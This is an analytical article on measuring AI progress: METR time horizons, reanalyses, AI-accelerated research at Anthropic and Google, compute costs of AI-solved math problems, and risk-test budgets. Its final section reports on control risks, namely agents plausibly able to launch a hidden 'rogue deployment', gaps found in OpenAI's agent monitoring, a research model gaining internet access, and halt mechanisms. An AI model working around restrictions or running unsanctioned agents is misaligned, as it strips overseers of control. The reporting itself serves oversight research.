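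METR is adding long tasks to address this, and there is evidence that this helps. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate in the original suite and 2.3 times the estimate with twice as many long tasks. The tasks added in November extend the range further, but timing people on tasks this long is expensive. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their work.

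### Self-contained tasks with automatic scores

The main objection in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are unrealistic. Each one is self-contained, comes with clear instructions, and has a result that a program can score. METR largely agrees. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work, and its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR defends the trend in time horizons more than their level. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and computer use. The horizons differed greatly and the data for any one benchmark were noisy, but together they pointed to a similar exponential trend. This makes it less likely that the growth is peculiar to METR's tasks. However, most of these benchmarks also have definite scores, so they can't show whether work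 that needs judgement follows the same trend. METR's own judgement tasks, on which models did worse, test this more directly.

The best evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what models do in real work comes from inside the companies, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam estimates that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Naam's comparison is for 80% reliability, but METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50%, so the 26.7-hour estimate is almost certainly too high. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of 27 hours, the gap shrinks to about 27-fold. Even that gap suggests that a company can't use METR's figure to plan which jobs to give its agents.

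### Do month-long tasks exist?

Very long tasks may differ in kind from shorter ones, a problem that better timings would not solve. Two people can't usefully share the job of finding one bug. A simple browser game takes a day and is easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually has parts that different people can build at the same time. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

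If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching improvement in the models. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

Claude agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks. Cotra guesses that agents already had a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on work specified this exactly, far above METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. The two measures have given similar results for tasks of up to about 20 hours, so the choice matters only now that models can finish longer ones.

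### How much depends on the analysis

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalyzes the trend, treating the times humans take on tasks as uncertain. METR's calculation treats these times as exact and ignores failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis.

The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times are all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which puts Opus 4.5's horizon anywhere from 2.3 to 12 hours. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, because someone giving up after eight hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest.

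Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

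Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they let the data determine the shape of that relationship, and their version predicted held-out results better. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

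GPT‑4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour two years later. Much of that rise was in the flat region, so it probably overstates how much the models improved. The growth since early 2025 took place above 30 minutes, so the same objection doesn't apply to it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The past trend is robust, but it is a weak basis for prediction. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable trends to the January 2026 data about equally well, and their predictions differ widely.

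### Why the trend became faster

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's change of tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the original suite and 131 days with the revised one. The revised suite lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT‑4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT‑5 by 55%, which made growth between them look faster. This explanation has firm support because METR measured many of the same models with both suites. It doesn't explain all of the acceleration, because even with the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was shorter than the long-run figure of seven months.

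*Reinforcement learning* is the most common explanation for the rest. The timing fits, because o1 came out in September 2024 and reasoning models soon dominated the top of METR's chart. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test without external tools that has not been a focus of this training. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning were responsible, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change there.

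Some evidence also counts against reinforcement learning having a very large effect. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without producing a sudden jump. An eight-hour horizon had seemed possible by then, but GPT‑5 reached less than half of that. The doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, which fits a steady contribution from reinforcement learning better than a single breakthrough. If the speed-up came from devoting a rapidly growing share of training to reinforcement learning, the trend should slow once that share can't grow much further. METR's November figure shows no clear return to a doubling time of seven months.

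*Larger inference budgets* also lengthen horizons, as the AI Security Institute's experiments with cybersecurity tasks showed. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, so its measurements include the gains that newer models get from using larger budgets. But larger budgets can't explain all of the growth, because horizons in the institute's tests also grew at a fixed budget, though more slowly. The institute found that the slope was 60% steeper at the high budget, so a doubling every 3.6 months at that budget would correspond to one about every 5.8 months at the low budget. Nobody has published the same comparison for METR's tasks, so it is unknown how much of METR's trend comes from larger budgets.

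*AI systems that speed up AI research* are the newest explanation and the hardest to check. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI doing research work, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence. It estimates that progress has doubled in speed since October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to increase to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, new methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of four to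 nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out faster when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate but based on their impressions.

Automated research can't explain why horizons began to grow faster in 2024, because METR's estimate covers only the period since October 2025. METR's horizons also don't show a further acceleration since then. For models released since 2024, the January suite gave a doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months), shorter than the 3.6 months METR reported in November. But the two figures come from different tasks, and METR's study of Anthropic used an internal version of Epoch's capabilities index instead of time horizons, so research may have sped up without showing up in this series.

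## Costs and consequences of buying capability with computation

Extra computation is worth buying only if the result would cost more to get some other way. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that firms give a job to AI because AI does it more cheaply than a person, and that an impressive demonstration doesn't show that it will. Mathematics has some of the best data for comparing these costs, because companies have released enough information about certain runs for outsiders to estimate what they cost.

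### What a solved problem costs

In December 2026 Binder estimated that the computation behind a typical solved problem cost about $110:

| | Problems with data | Average operations | Range of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | $7 to $330 | $110 |
| Formalising it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | $10 to $8,200 | $940 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | 6.5 × 10²³ | | $2.7 million |

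Companies rarely publish how much computation a proof took, so Binder had to infer the number of arithmetic operations from whatever data they did release. The averages all imply a price of about $4.10 for 10¹⁸ operations. (The dollar ranges above apply that price to Binder's lowest and highest counts.)

The Navier–Stokes figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the size of its model. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and Binder's estimate works out to 5 × 10¹² operations per token. A model needs about two operations per token for every *parameter*, or internal setting, that it uses, so the estimate fits a model that uses 2.5 trillion parameters at a time. If the model uses half as many, the run took about half as much computation.

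Other estimates for ordinary problems are similar. At the same rate, $110 buys about five million tokens, which is within the range that Leech and colleagues gave for the average result in OpenAI's October release. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates that the unit distance proof cost under $100. OpenAI had released 120 pages of summarised reasoning, and Rybin assumed that the original was twenty times as long, which would be at most two million tokens at no more than $50 per million.

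OpenAI's cost estimate for the ten results it announced on 1 August is ambiguous. The company wrote, in a passage that The Algorithmic Bridge quotes, that the tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of GPT‑5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, takes this as the cost of each problem, but it could also be the total for all ten, or about $200 each.

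Customers pay more than the computation itself costs. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its target problems in September would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT‑6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes group's share would be $6.5 million, more than twice Binder's estimate.

Binder also leaves out the cost of training, because companies train these models mainly for coding and other commercial work. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to try one more problem with an existing model, but it doesn't show what it cost to make such runs possible.

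### Paying for the failures

As Willison points out, OpenAI did not report how many problems it had spent money on in August without finding a solution. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a solution takes 1/p attempts on average and has an expected cost of

c / p.

In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of roughly 4,000 problems, or 5.9%. If every attempt cost $110, each full solution cost about $1,900. Failed attempts may well have cost more than successful ones, since a run can stop once it has a proof but may otherwise continue until its budget runs out. In May, Rybin had estimated a 0.4% success rate for a single attempt by GPT‑5.5 Pro at a minor open problem.

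For comparison, Binder estimates that a mathematician spends about 0.37 years of full-time research on one paper. Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year, including overheads:

| | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds | $110 |
| 5.9% succeed, and failures cost the same | $1,900 |
| 5.9% succeed, and failures cost three times as much | $5,400 |
| 0.4% succeed, and failures cost the same | $27,500 |
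| A researcher's time on one paper | $55,500 |

The computation is cheaper in every row, but these are averages over many problems. Rybin suspects that the 0.4% arises mostly because the model can solve a small share of the problems, rather than because it has a small chance on every one. If so, someone who wants the answer to a particular question could pay for 250 attempts and still have almost no chance of getting it.

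Checking can cost more than the attempts. At a success rate of 5.9%, about 16 attempts fail for each one that succeeds. If every failed attempt produced a plausible proof, and an expert paid $75 an hour took two hours to find each mistake, rejecting all 16 would cost $2,400. Trying to formalise all 17 candidates in Lean would cost about $16,000 at Binder's average, so a cheaper check has to come first.

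The estimate of human effort is also rough. Binder says that one paper's worth of effort is probably an optimistic estimate for these problems, and notes that Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. At $150,000 a year, the $2.7 million for Navier–Stokes would pay for 18 years of one researcher's time, but mathematicians had together spent far longer than that on the problem without settling it. If the rest of OpenAI's September effort cost the same per token, the whole effort cost about $6.2 million, well above the $1 million prize.

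Work that needs judgement doesn't have a comparable price yet. Kirgis and colleagues had two agents write papers, and each used less than $1,500 of model calls. Experts rejected both papers, so nobody knows what an acceptable one would cost.

### What a model can do depends on who pays

A released model has no single level of capability, because its results depend on how much its user spends. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using its Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in cryptography. The prompts included instructions to ignore easy finds. A customer who spent $100 on the same search might have concluded that the model couldn't find such weaknesses.

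Expensive runs can therefore show what models will later do cheaply. In an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt expected that the models of the time could solve some minor conjectures at "pass at 1 million", meaning with about a million attempts. Rybin's estimate in May works out to one success in 250 attempts. If each attempt cost a dollar, the price of a solution would have fallen from about $1 million to $250. Litt and Rybin were both guessing, and had different problems in mind, so the comparison suggests that the price is falling but can't show how fast.

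Safety researchers could deliberately produce such previews by running a few tests at budgets hardly anyone can afford. If the price of a given result fell tenfold each year, a run that costs $2.7 million today would cost $27,000 in two years, and governments would have those two years to prepare.

Until prices fall, people with more computation can do more with the same model. At Binder's prices, a university group with $10,000 could pay for about 90 attempts at ordinary problems but less than 0.4% of the Navier–Stokes run. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. His figure is loose, but the Navier–Stokes run cost about 25,000 times as much as Binder's typical solution.

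Money alone doesn't give outsiders the same capability as the companies that develop the models, because those companies keep some of their strongest models for themselves and can restrict the ones they sell. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Fable 5, that it limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models. An outside laboratory that can afford a long run might still be unable to buy the same help with AI research that Anthropic's staff get.

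Rumours of a solution become more valuable when a search costs millions. If a company thinks a $2.7 million search has a 5% chance of success, its expected cost per solution is $54 million. News that someone else has succeeded might raise the chance to 50% and cut the expected cost to $5.4 million. OpenAI launched its September effort after such a rumour, and Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to start a race costing millions. Researchers with a nearly finished proof and a small budget have the most to lose, so they have a reason to keep quiet or publish before they are ready.

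### Agents that speed up AI research

AI companies can also spend inference compute on AI research, using agents to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this leads to better training methods, the next model works better as an agent and can speed up the next round of research. The process keeps accelerating only if each round of improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

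Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because experiments still need chips and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. It also cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies a factor of about eight. Cotra's estimate was about ten. By any of these estimates, a company whose staff work four times as fast would make progress less than twice as fast.

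METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

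The public part of the evidence is a version of Epoch's capabilities index that Anthropic maintains. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

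METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, assuming that overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). Largely because of METR's report, all of them now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than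 a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. The surprise is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it is also a reason to doubt any new date based on that model.

Earlier forecasters were also cautious. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

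Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR is independent in some respects, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies. However, Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that these companies give it access and free tokens.

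Redactions changed how an earlier Anthropic document read. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

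### Evidence of a smaller speed-up

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

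On 29 November, however, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements could both be true. AI's help may have grown after October, or AI may be doing a large share of the work while the pace stays the same because discoveries are getting harder. The October statement is better evidence for the period it covers because it is based on measurements. Google and Anthropic may also differ, which would fit METR's lower estimate for all developers together.

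Public data on algorithms showed little acceleration up to August. METR's note covered seven records of progress, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of a chess program, and none clearly sped up. Reports of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, rose sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. One possible reason is that people have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities. Companies may also be keeping better training methods secret.

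Six improvements since 2010 had lowered one of the seven records, the exponent of matrix multiplication, by 0.0024 in total. The method OpenAI published in October has since lowered it by another 0.12, but the method won't make training faster.

Runaway progress may also be limited because some training methods bring large gains only in large training runs. If agents improve methods while computing power stays fixed, they will miss these gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for runaway progress but expects the effect to be small, given how companies probably measure progress. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

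### Stating the budget of a risk test

Before a company releases a model, it may test whether the model can help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. If the model succeeds at such a task in 0.1% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one.

A report that a model failed a task is incomplete unless it includes the number of attempts, the tokens allowed for each, the harness, and whether the model received feedback. No model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have made the task look impossible.

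The right budget for testing a model depends on the threat. A few hundred dollars may be enough to test what a lone amateur could do with the model, but testing what a government's hackers could do takes far more. Because the price of computation falls, a company that sells a model for years also has to repeat its cheaper tests at higher budgets, or choose an initial budget that allows for the fall.

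### Limits on long runs

During a long run, an agent that works around a restriction can continue for hours before anyone checks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI found it plausible that the companies' own agents had both the ability and a motive to launch a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

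Companies monitor their agents, but the monitoring can have gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version in place up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production system, but METR has not verified this.

OpenAI later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's new measures. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, which are arguments from evidence that a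 system is safe, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

Agents can do ambitious research without the live internet, as the Navier–Stokes agents did with a stored copy. The 35-second limit is short compared with a run of several days, but agents writing at the Navier–Stokes group's average speed would produce about 14 million more tokens before they stopped. A halt order also comes only after a person or a monitor notices a problem. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.
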